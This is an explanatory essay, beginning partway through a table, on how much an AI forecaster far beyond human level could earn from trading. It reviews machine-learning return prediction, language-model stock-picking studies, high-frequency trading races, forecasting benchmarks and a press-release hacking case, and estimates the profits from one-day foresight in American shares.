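|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2024 election | $3.7 billion in total |
| Bitcoin on Bitfinex, a leading exchange, August 2017 to February 2018 | $0.4 billion a day |
| Netflix shares, around the same time | $3 billion a day |
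| All American shares, recent years | More than $500 billion a day |
| American government bonds, recent years | $1 trillion a day |
| Currencies, 2025 | Nearly $10 trillion a day |

Prediction markets have grown since 2024, but even if Polymarket's total election trading had been ten times larger, it would be less than a tenth of one day's trading in American shares.

A capable AI with almost no money could plausibly make its first few million dollars in young markets within a year. To make billions from trading, it would need to move into shares, bonds and currencies, where it would compete with firms such as Jane Street for much smaller pricing errors. An AI company that already has billions to invest would start in those larger markets, so the fast growth possible for an account as small as $35 would hardly help it.

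## What machine learning has added, and what competition takes away

In the large markets, the best public evidence on how much investors earn from better prediction comes from machine learning. A machine-learning program finds patterns in data without a person specifying them, so it can combine hundreds of weak signals that no analyst could weigh by hand. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compares such programs, and most later work builds on that comparison.

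### Why explaining less than 1% of returns can pay

Gu, Kelly and Xiu used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. Their programs saw 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns, along with eight measures of economic conditions. The programs learned from earlier data and then forecast returns from 1987 to 2016. The measure of accuracy was:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared returns)

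A forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The best neural network, a program built from layers of simple adjustable calculations, scored 0.40%. A regression on three well-known characteristics scored 0.16%. An ordinary regression on all the signals scored −3.46% because it fitted noise in the data.

An R² of 0.4% means that forecasts and returns have a correlation of 0.063. If both follow bell curves, the forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time. This is little use for a single share, but the gains add up over many:

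yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ √(12 × monthly R² × number of independent shares)

For one share, this gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.22. Gu, Kelly and Xiu simulated buying the 10% of shares with the highest forecast returns and selling short the 10% with the lowest, and got a ratio of 1.35 before trading costs. By the formula, that is equivalent to about 38 independent bets a month, far fewer than the number of shares, mainly because shares tend to move together.

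Small improvements in accuracy would be very valuable if trading were free. Under the Kelly rule, growth depends on the square of the Sharpe ratio, so it rises in proportion to R². With 38 independent bets a month, an R² of 0.4% would in theory multiply capital by 2.5 each year, and an R² of 1% would multiply it by almost ten. A forecaster could leave 99% of the variation in returns unexplained and still grow its capital as fast as the AI argument requires, until trading costs and limited capacity stopped it.

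### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

More complex models might raise R² further. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the market is, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. In their most striking test, they applied random formulas to turn 15 variables, such as the market's dividend yield, into 12,000 features. The model learned from only the previous 12 months of returns, yet it seemed to time the American market well.

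Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that such a model has little room to learn anything. When features greatly outnumber months, its forecast is just a weighted average of the past 12 returns. A month gets more weight if its 15 variables resemble today's, and the similarity is approximately:

similarity = e^(−2 × squared distance between the two months' variables)

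The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The model's positions therefore follow the direction of recent returns, a form of momentum. The positions are also smaller when the variables have been changing sharply, because all the distances are then larger.

This strategy happened to suit the historical data. To test whether the model had learned this from the data, Nagel altered the returns so that gains tended to reverse instead of continue. The model still bet on gains continuing, and lost money on a risk-adjusted basis. In another test, he scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive content but kept their persistence and volatility. The model did almost as well as before.

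Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that such criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They may be right about complex models with plenty of data, since Nagel's argument is mainly about short samples. But his experiment with reversed returns is hard to rebut in the case of the 12-month model. It also points to a problem for any forecaster that learns from past prices. Financial history is short compared with the number of patterns it might contain, and using a bigger model does not add more data.

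### What remains after realistic restrictions

Many of machine learning's simulated profits come from shares that are hard to trade. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) tested several methods on American shares. Before any shares were excluded, the strategies earned between 0.95% and 2.18% a month from 1987 to 2017, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023). Excluding the smallest companies cut risk-adjusted returns by 62%, finews.asia reports. Excluding companies without a credit rating cut them by 68%, and excluding those in financial distress cut them by 80%.

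Trading costs reduced the profits further, because the programs traded often and took extreme positions. Simpler methods lost a similar proportion of their returns under the same restrictions, so machine learning kept its relative advantage. Avramov and colleagues also found that some of the programs' purchases remained profitable in recent years. An investor who only buys shares could therefore still benefit, though by much less than the headline returns.

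Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and colleagues got a far more favourable result when they tested a program on about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). Each quarter the program replaced some of a fund's shares with similar ones that it predicted would do better. It used only public information and kept the fund's risk and number of holdings about the same. The managers' own choices had earned $2.8 million a quarter more than their benchmarks. The program's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it beat 93% of the managers.

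According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the program was a random forest, not a language model. It averaged the predictions of many decision trees, and the researchers retrained it every year on 170 variables. It relied mostly on simple ones such as company size and trading volume. DeHaan says a firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts, but that processing so much public information was expensive. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that prices leave enough errors to pay for research.

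One fund might have gained the $17.1 million, or $68 million a year, if no other fund had the program. If half of the 3,300 funds had existed at any one time and all of those had used it, together they would have gained about $113 billion a year. That is more than French's estimate of total spending on active management of American shares in 2006, and other active investors would have had to lose the same amount. Noh accepts that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

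The test also let the program use random forests, which no manager could have used in 1991 because computer scientists developed them in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. Researchers who know which methods worked later can hardly avoid this kind of hindsight, even if they train the program only on data from before each trade.

### Language models that pick shares

Hindsight is a bigger problem for language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. A model trained in 2024 has accounts of the pandemic in its training data, so its "forecast" of airline shares for March 2020 may partly reflect what actually happened. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. Telling the model to ignore later information does not reliably remove the bias.

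Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes existed. Each night from April 2025 to January 2026, a leading American language model searched the web, chose what to read and rated every share in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. The ratings ran from −5 to +5. The researchers simulated buying the 20 highest-rated shares when the market opened and holding them until the next morning.

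This portfolio gained about 50% in nine months, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for the market and other standard influences, Chen and Pu put its alpha at 0.184% a day, or 46% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. (Their tables give 0.334% and 3.23, probably because they updated the data without revising all the text.) They could not distinguish the alpha of the lowest-rated shares from zero, and suggest this is because companies announce good news clearly but obscure bad news. However, their estimates for these shares were between −0.1% and −0.2% a day, about as far from zero as the top portfolio's alpha, so the model may have had some ability to identify losers that the test was too imprecise to confirm.

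The alpha for the winners may be too high. The regression estimates that the portfolio moved less than half as much as the market, which is implausible for a model whose top picks included Nvidia, Broadcom and the software company AppLovin. A likely explanation is that the portfolio's returns run from one morning to the next, while the standard measure of the market's return runs from one afternoon to the next. This mismatch would hide much of the portfolio's market risk, so the regression would count the reward for that risk as alpha. The raw difference between gains of 50% and 26% is only about 0.1% a day, and some of that may reflect a good year for AI companies, which the standard adjustments don't cover.

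Chen and Pu argue that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the alpha, but they count only the gap between buying and selling prices. The portfolio replaced 57% of its shares each day, so an alpha of 0.184% a day is an edge of about 0.32% on each purchase. If each stock has a daily trading volume of $1 billion and daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law of price impact implies that the most profitable purchase is about $6 million, after allowing for the cost of selling. The whole strategy then earns about $20 million a year. The model's top picks have much higher volumes. At $10 billion a day each, the strategy would earn about $200 million a year. If the true alpha is 0.1% a day, both profits fall by more than four fifths, because profit rises with the cube of the edge.

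*Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes a slower strategy from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's system forecast the long-term cash flows of every company in the S&P 500. FutureSearch then tracked an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares that looked most underpriced and sold short those that looked most overpriced. By May 2026, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha of 21% a year. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool, which is weak evidence that it didn't expect the returns to last.

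Both records are short. The FutureSearch portfolio's Sharpe ratio implies a t-statistic of about 2.7 after nine months, and Chen and Pu report 2.46 for their alpha. Neither is close to the 4.4 needed to rule out luck among 10,000 managers, and many people have tried AI stock picking without publishing their results. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2.43 needs more than three years to reach 4.4, and AI companies replace their models much sooner than that. Chen and Pu always used the latest version, so their nine months may combine the skill of several models.

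Paper portfolios also trade without moving prices, paying lenders for borrowed shares or alerting rivals. Real funds' returns already reflect these effects, but researchers have to infer which funds used AI. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT answer questions about companies' plans from transcripts of their calls with investors. They measured how much these answers helped to explain each fund's trades beyond ordinary financial data. After ChatGPT's launch, hedge funds that seemed to rely heavily on such information earned 3% to 5% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that relied on it little. The advantage was smaller when ChatGPT had more outages. Other investment companies that seemed to use AI had no significant gain.

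The measure may partly identify funds that were good at interpreting these calls in their own way. By this measure, 19% of hedge fund companies had begun using generative AI in 2022, although ChatGPT did not launch until 30 November of that year. (Programmers could use the underlying model from March.) The pattern with outages is some evidence that the tool itself mattered. Even if all the advantage came from AI, a fund that earned an extra 3% to 5% a year would take 14 to 23 years to double its money relative to its rivals.

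### When many traders use the same tools

AI reduces the cost of research for everyone who can buy it. FutureSearch estimates that analysing the whole S&P 500 once with AI costs at least $10,000, or about $20 per company, and that experts would need at least 1,000 hours to do the same work. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, a single informed trader made $200,000 from trading one company's shares. If anyone could buy the same information for $20, about 736 traders would find it worth buying. Together they would make less than $15,000 from trading and spend nearly all of it on the research.

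Traders can also learn from one another through prices. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July, models a market with human and AI traders. Each human receives a private, imprecise signal of an asset's value. The AI traders see only the price and learn by trial and error which trades make money. Whatever strategies they start with, they all end up with the best one for a trader who knows only the price. As more AI traders enter, the profit of each falls to zero.

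In this model, fully rational humans always earn more than the AI traders, and even naive humans, who ignore what the price reveals, usually do. The AI traders beat the naive humans only when noise trading is light and the private signals are moderately accurate. Heavy noise trading makes prices too unreliable to learn from. Very accurate signals are worth more than anything the AI can infer from the price, and very poor ones leave too little information in the price for the AI to learn from.

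This limits programs that only study prices. It applies much less to an AI that reads company accounts or works out which drug will pass its trial, because such a system has a private signal. It therefore belongs with the humans in the model, and a forecaster whose signal was much better than anyone else's would do very well.

Programs that learn by trading also make it harder for one another to learn. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated a market based on ten American shares. Their AI traders used neural networks to learn how much to invest, given public information and the effect of their own orders. A single trader came close to the best possible strategy. When several traders were learning at once, each one's experiments moved prices, and the others could not distinguish those movements from real patterns. The traders then bet too aggressively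 as their number grew, and did not cut back enough when they became large.

These mistakes lowered the traders' profits and left prices more predictable than they would have been with perfectly rational traders. A forecaster that recognized the mistakes could profit from them, so competition between mediocre AI traders would not necessarily eliminate the opportunities available to a much better one.

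The algorithms in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, by contrast, learned to hold back and keep profits high. Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented this by not letting their traders respond to past trades, so the two results are compatible. In the example from Kyle's model, a perfect cartel of ten informed traders would make $200,000 instead of $115,000, but each member would get only a tenth of it. Collusion also gives outsiders a reason to enter, since a new trader who doesn't hold back can take most of what the others leave.

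### Races to trade first

When traders all recognize an opportunity, the fastest takes it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the S&P 500. When the price of one jumps, a trader can profit by buying or selling the other before its price moves too. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only seven by 2011. Firms had spent heavily to become faster, including about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that cut three milliseconds from a round trip.

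Competition changed how fast a trader had to be to win each opportunity, but it did not shrink the typical profit. Traders spent the winnings on cables and computers. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated the total profit for this pair at about $75 million a year.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured such races directly. They obtained London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary data leaves out. Shares in each of the largest British companies had about one race a minute. The average race lasted 79 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. The average prize was only around £2, but they estimated that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

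That is about 1% of the $500 billion pool, so winning every race would not make a forecaster decisively rich. Intelligence would not help much in these races, because the signals need no interpretation and a language model that takes one second to read a headline is more than 12,000 times too slow for the average race. An AI could design faster trading programs, but it would be competing with firms already close to the limits set by the speed of light.

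The races still show that an advantage lasts only until others match it. If a piece of news takes an hour of careful reasoning to understand, the first trader to understand it can profit until a second one does. If several firms have models that need only ten seconds, they compete over seconds, and starting first matters more than reasoning slightly better.

### Crowded trades

When one trader is forced to sell, all the others who hold the same positions lose money, as in the LTCM crisis. Khandani and Lo studied a later case in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Many funds that relied on computer models suffered large losses within days, although the market as a whole moved little. A simple simulated strategy that bought recent losers and shorted recent winners lost 6.85% between 7 and 9 August, then regained 5.92% on 10 August. A fund that ran it with positions four times as large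 would have lost more than a quarter of its capital before the recovery. Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more funds had probably sold similar portfolios quickly.

The losses of July 2026 had a similar cause. Situational Awareness and its imitators shared a belief about the companies that supply AI developers, but there is no good evidence that they also shared an algorithm.

Language models could make such crowding more common. They learn from much the same text and search the same websites, so investors who ask them for advice may get similar answers. Micron was among the 20 shares that Chen and Pu's model rated most highly on average in 2025, and it was also one of Situational Awareness's largest holdings. A single example proves little, especially since many human analysts liked Micron too. But a forecaster that trades on conclusions any good model would reach has to consider that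 its rivals may all sell at once.

### How long a leader keeps its edge

Suppose one company has the best forecasting AI in the world and its rivals have models a few months behind. The rivals' trades push prices towards their models' forecasts. The leader can then profit only to the extent that its own model's forecasts are better than theirs.

In Kyle's model, profit is proportional to the standard deviation of this exclusive knowledge. Under the square-root law, it is proportional to the cube of it. If the rivals' knowledge is a part of the leader's and prices fully reflect it, the leader keeps the following share of the profit it would make with no rivals:

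| Share of the leader's explained variance that rivals can also explain | Profit kept in Kyle's model | Profit kept under the square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 32% | 3% |

The value of a few months' lead therefore depends on how fast forecasting improves. If the variance that the best model can explain doubles every year, rivals six months behind can explain 71% of the variance that the leader can. The leader then keeps 54% of its profit in Kyle's model and 16% under the square-root law. If rivals are three months behind, it keeps 40% and 6% respectively. Faster progress makes the same lead more valuable, so a leader would benefit most when AI was improving very quickly.

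Before its rivals begin to catch up, the leader could multiply its capital by about 9.5 in six months, assuming a Sharpe ratio of 3, full Kelly stakes and no trading costs. If it began with $1 billion, it could in theory make $8.5 billion. If rivals then learned to explain three quarters of what its model could, its edge would halve and its Sharpe ratio would fall to 1.5. Growth would drop from 90-fold a year to about threefold, and limits on capacity would reduce it further.

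These calculations may understate the leader's advantage, because rivals with a capable model still need data, trading systems and permission to trade before they can compete. Established trading firms already have all three, however, so if a developer sold access to its best model, they could be using it to compete with the developer within days.

Secrecy can make a lead last much longer, as it has at Renaissance. An AI developer could keep its best model for its own trading, as Mollick predicted, but it could not stop other developers from independently building one as good.

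## Whether the evidence covers a forecaster far beyond human level

The record of funds, trading firms and stock-picking programs shows how hard it has been for people and their software to beat market prices. A much better forecaster might find errors in those prices that nobody else could.

### Efficiency depends on the trader

Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, use chess to illustrate their idea of relative efficiency. The moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, are efficient relative to most players, who cannot find better ones, but not relative to the program Stockfish, which can.

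Prices may likewise be efficient relative to every fund manager but not relative to a machine that infers more from the same documents.

The difference in skill would have to be large. A chess player who is only somewhat better than you still makes mistakes you can spot. Prices are not fully efficient relative to people either, since Yudkowsky and Soares say some of their friends made good money by foreseeing how Covid lockdowns would affect shares.

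Unlike markets, chess has no hidden information or randomness. A share price can turn out to be badly wrong because of something no forecaster could have known. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such limits exist, and they doubt that even a superintelligence could calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun.

### Irreducible error and chaos

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because these events have high irreducible error (uncertainty that no forecaster could remove with the information available).

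Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. In 2010 he and several colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for cinema takings. But his argument is about the next couple of years, and he allows that a real superintelligence might be different.

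Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, objects that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He compares results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Prediction markets improved on that by 0.04 in the sports data, while professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most questions are about world events. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of it a better forecaster could remove.

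Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a physical reason to expect a limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If it doubles at a steady rate, then:

time until the forecast fails = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measuring the present a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict.

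Chaos is a strong argument against detailed forecasts of the distant future, but a trader can profit by repeatedly forecasting one day ahead. Much of what moves share prices has also already happened before investors learn of it. For example, a company announces its quarterly sales after the quarter is over, so chaos does not prevent a forecaster from working out those sales from other evidence before the announcement. It may still prevent a forecaster from knowing about tomorrow's accidents or how investors will react to them.

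### AI forecasters against the best humans

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. In the individual rankings, humans still took the top four places that summer, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

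Bots have done at least as well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. A bot from the AI forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held first place and four other places in the top ten of the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, warns that these are more like exhibition results than strict tests. Luck matters a lot in such contests, and Preseen's bot was 40th at one point in the summer.

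A separate benchmark gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts it used date from 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

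Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is more sceptical. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says it has not found language models that match them in its own work, though its sample is small. It also objects that an AI that anchors its forecasts to market prices can change them only when the market moves. Such an AI would have no edge in trading. The best evidence against this view is that Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

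AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but that is little evidence of how far it can go beyond them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots' scores should soon level off. Alexander wrote in July that a year would give a good idea of who was right and two years should settle it.

### How good a forecaster could be

Alexander gives 70% odds that AI will go far beyond top humans. To estimate where it might stop, he uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, scores up to 50. He then makes three guesses at the highest possible score:

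- 56, if the best AI's lead over the best people matches prediction markets' lead over simple statistical models.
- 65, if AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals.
- 85, if people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess. He puts the best players about three pawns short of perfect play, which is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

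These guesses are sensitive to the figure used for Samotsvety. The 50 comes from its own published record, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. Using 40 would reduce the second guess to 45 and the third to about 55.

He next imagines a prediction market whose traders are about as good as the best human forecasters. The market puts the chance of some event at 50%, and the event later happens. He estimates that the three best-possible forecasters would, on average, have put the chance at 54%, 56% and 62%. These figures imply a very large betting edge, even though they make the forecasters sound only slightly better than the market.

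To see why, suppose that half of all the events the market puts at 50% happen. Let p be the forecaster's probability for each event, and suppose the forecaster is calibrated, so that 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. Across all the events, p must then average 50%. But events with a high p happen more often, so they make up more of the events that happen. Among those, the average of p is:

E[p × p] ÷ E[p] = 2E[p²]

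The variance of p is E[p²] − 0.25. If the average is 62%, E[p²] is 0.31 and the variance is 0.06. The typical gap between p and the price is the square root of the variance, or about 24 percentage points. For instance, the forecaster might give half the events a 74% chance and the other half a 26% chance.

The table assumes that the gap is the same size for every event, and uses the earlier formula for growth under the Kelly rule.

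| Average forecast for events that happen | Typical gap from the price | Edge | Squared error removed | Growth per bet with Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 14 points | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| 56% | 17 points | 35% | 12% | 6% |
| 62% | 24 points | 49% | 24% | 13% |

Even the best of these forecasters leaves 76% of the squared error. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most of the error is irreducible, a forecaster could still turn $1 million into $10 billion in about 73 bets if it could keep increasing its stakes. Large profits would be impossible only if people were already so close to the limit that almost none of the remaining error was predictable. That may be closer to true for the shares of large companies, because professional traders compete much harder over them than over questions about world events.

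### Hackers who read the news early

The one real test of what traders can earn by knowing the news in advance came between 2010 and 2015, when hackers broke into three companies that distribute press releases (Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire) and passed unpublished earnings announcements to a group of traders. The traders often had less than an hour to use them. In May 2013, for example, a company sent a distributor a profit warning 36 minutes before it was published. The traders used that time to bet that the company's shares would fall, and made $511,000.

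The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the total profits at more than $100 million. That is about $20 million a year, an eighth of what Jane Street made on an average trading day in 2025.

Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire and Charles Martineau measured how the hackers' trading affected prices in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2022). The hackers could read different companies' releases at different times, so the researchers could compare exposed announcements with secure ones. The illegal trading caused 15% more of the earnings news to enter prices before publication. Market makers responded by widening their spreads, as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts, although they did not know what the traders knew.

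The SEC used data analysis to find people who repeatedly traded just before announcements, and it charged members of the group in August 2015. A forecaster that predicted the same announcements legally would show a similar trading pattern and would probably have to explain to investigators how it made its forecasts.

The hackers' profits are not an upper limit on what a superhuman forecaster could earn. The traders had limited time and capital, and larger bets would have made them easier to catch. In Kyle's model, a lone informed trader who places one order moves the price, on average, halfway to what they know the asset is worth, so these traders could probably have made more by betting more.

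They could read the whole announcement, though. Knowing only whether the results were good would have been much less useful. *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, covers large American companies that reported second-quarter results by the end of July. Among those that beat analysts' forecasts for both sales and profits, 104 saw their shares rise over the following trading day and 106 saw them fall. SIFMA suggests that investors cared more about what companies said about the future. Akey and colleagues found that the hackers' group used the wording of announcements as well as the numbers.

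### What perfect foresight for one day would earn

A trader who knew tomorrow's prices would not have to interpret any news. No real forecaster could know them all, but the profit from knowing them is an upper limit on the profit from predictions one day ahead.

Suppose a trader knows how far every American share will move over the next day, apart from the effect of the trader's own orders. The trader buys those that will rise, shorts those that will fall, and closes each position a day later. Each order is at most 10% of the share's daily volume, because there is little evidence that the square-root law of price impact holds for larger orders.

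SIFMA counted 17.4 billion shares traded a day in July 2026. Recent daily trading has been worth more than $500 billion, so the calculation uses $500 billion as a cautious figure. SIFMA also reports option-implied volatility of 17.2% a year for the S&P 500, or about 1.1% a day. Individual shares move more than the index, so the calculation assumes 2% for each.

If a share will move by a fraction r, the profit on an order of Q dollars is:

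Q × (|r| − 2 × ⅔ × σ√(Q/V))

The 2 accounts for the price impact the trader pays for when opening and closing the position. At 10% of daily volume, these costs total 0.84%, while the average share moves 1.6%. The trader places smaller orders in shares that will move less than about 1.3%. If daily moves follow a bell curve, the total profit averages $454 million a day, or $114 billion a year.

This is almost three times Jane Street's trading revenue for 2025, from American shares alone. The trader would never need positions worth more than $50 billion. A small account could also grow quickly, because the trader could put all of it into shares that were about to move 5%. Before costs, $1 million would become $600 million in about 131 trading days. The account would then be roughly as large as the total orders that all such shares could absorb on a typical day.

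Several things would reduce the $114 billion. Market makers would learn that someone in the market was nearly always right, and would move their prices further after each order. If noise traders' net orders in each share typically equal 5% of its volume, and market makers know that they face a trader with perfect foresight, Kyle's model gives a rough estimate of $63 billion a year in profit. That is still too high, because it is calculated as if each share's price were independent of the others.

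Some of the losers would also stop trading, but most would probably continue, because $114 billion is only about 0.16% of the value of American shares. That is a quarter of the yearly cost of active investing that French measured.

Financing would be an obstacle mainly at the start. A new trader would have trouble borrowing money, or enough shares to sell short, but lenders would probably compete for the trader's business after seeing a few months without a losing day. Detection would be a more lasting obstacle. Regulators would investigate anyone who traded profitably ahead of every takeover and profit warning, and rivals who recognized the trader's orders would copy them.

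### What weaker foresight would earn

Much of tomorrow's news hasn't happened yet, so the real question is how much of each day's price movement a forecaster could predict. The next table repeats the calculation for less accurate forecasts, using the same assumptions:

| Correlation between forecast and price move | Variance explained | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $114 billion |
| 0.5 | 25% | $31 billion |
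| 0.25 | 6% | $5.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 1% | $0.3 billion |

Even an extraordinarily good forecaster, able to explain a quarter of the variation in tomorrow's prices, would make less from American shares than Jane Street made in total in 2025. A forecaster that could explain 1% of the variation would make about 1/340 of the profit from perfect foresight, because it would have a smaller edge on each trade and would also place smaller orders.

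The smaller profits are more sensitive to the assumptions. If price impact is half as large, as Bouchaud reports for American shares, the profit in the last row quadruples to $1.3 billion, while the profit in the first row rises only to $153 billion. A forecaster could also earn more from predictions that take weeks to come true, because it would open and close positions less often.

*Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?* (Song and Jain, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which AI investors predict the future more accurately than traditional investors. Depending on how the market works, the AI investors may still fail to beat it in the long run, and may even die out.

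Nobody has measured how much of a share's daily movement is predictable in principle. Alexander's ceilings are mostly for geopolitical questions, and his highest is equivalent to explaining 24% of the variance when the market probability is 50%. If the forecaster could also explain 24% of the variance in daily share price movements, it would make about $30 billion a year from this strategy. To make several times more from American shares, it would need either much better foresight than Alexander's highest guess or another way of trading on that foresight.

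### Making money from more than forecasts

A trader can speed up the correction of a price by publishing the research behind the trade. Some short sellers bet against a company, then release a report accusing it of fraud. If readers believe the report, the price falls within hours, and the short seller avoids a long wait in which lenders might demand more collateral. The position is also easier to close, because other investors are rushing to sell just when the short seller needs to buy.

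Publishing research does not remove the cost of building a position before publication. Hindenburg Research's 2023 report on India's Adani Group cut the market value of the group's companies by more than $100 billion. By its own account, Hindenburg made only about $4 million from an arrangement with an investor who had bet against them. A forecaster would also need a reputation that made people believe its research, and could face prosecution for manipulation if it published something misleading.

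Selling forecasts avoids price impact and margin calls, and works for questions nobody can bet on. FutureSearch, for example, charged Alexander $8 to forecast whether a project to end the common cold would succeed. Its system took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Alexander expects businesses to ask such systems, before starting a project, how much money it will make. But competition keeps the price of a forecast low. Alexander got a similar answer from Preseen, and a human superforecaster's range included both answers, so a seller can charge much more only if its forecasts are clearly better than its competitors'.

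A forecaster that can also do other work could start companies, where its predictions would give it an advantage in choosing which products to build and which research to pursue. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things other than forecasting, and notes that it could hire human workers as any business does. If he is right, a superhuman AI might have little edge as a trader and still become very rich.

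A company also avoids more of the limits on trading. Its customers can gain from dealing with it, so its profits are not limited to what other traders lose, and its greater knowledge gives customers no reason to leave. Irreducible error is also less of an obstacle, because a company that invents a product does not have to predict whether someone else will invent it. Anthropic's revenue run rate, for example, is already well above what any trading firm made in 2025.

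Companies still need capital, face rivals who copy their products, and take longer to grow than a small trading account with a large edge. A drug company has to wait years for trial results even if it predicted them correctly on the first day, and a manufacturer has to build factories before it can sell anything.
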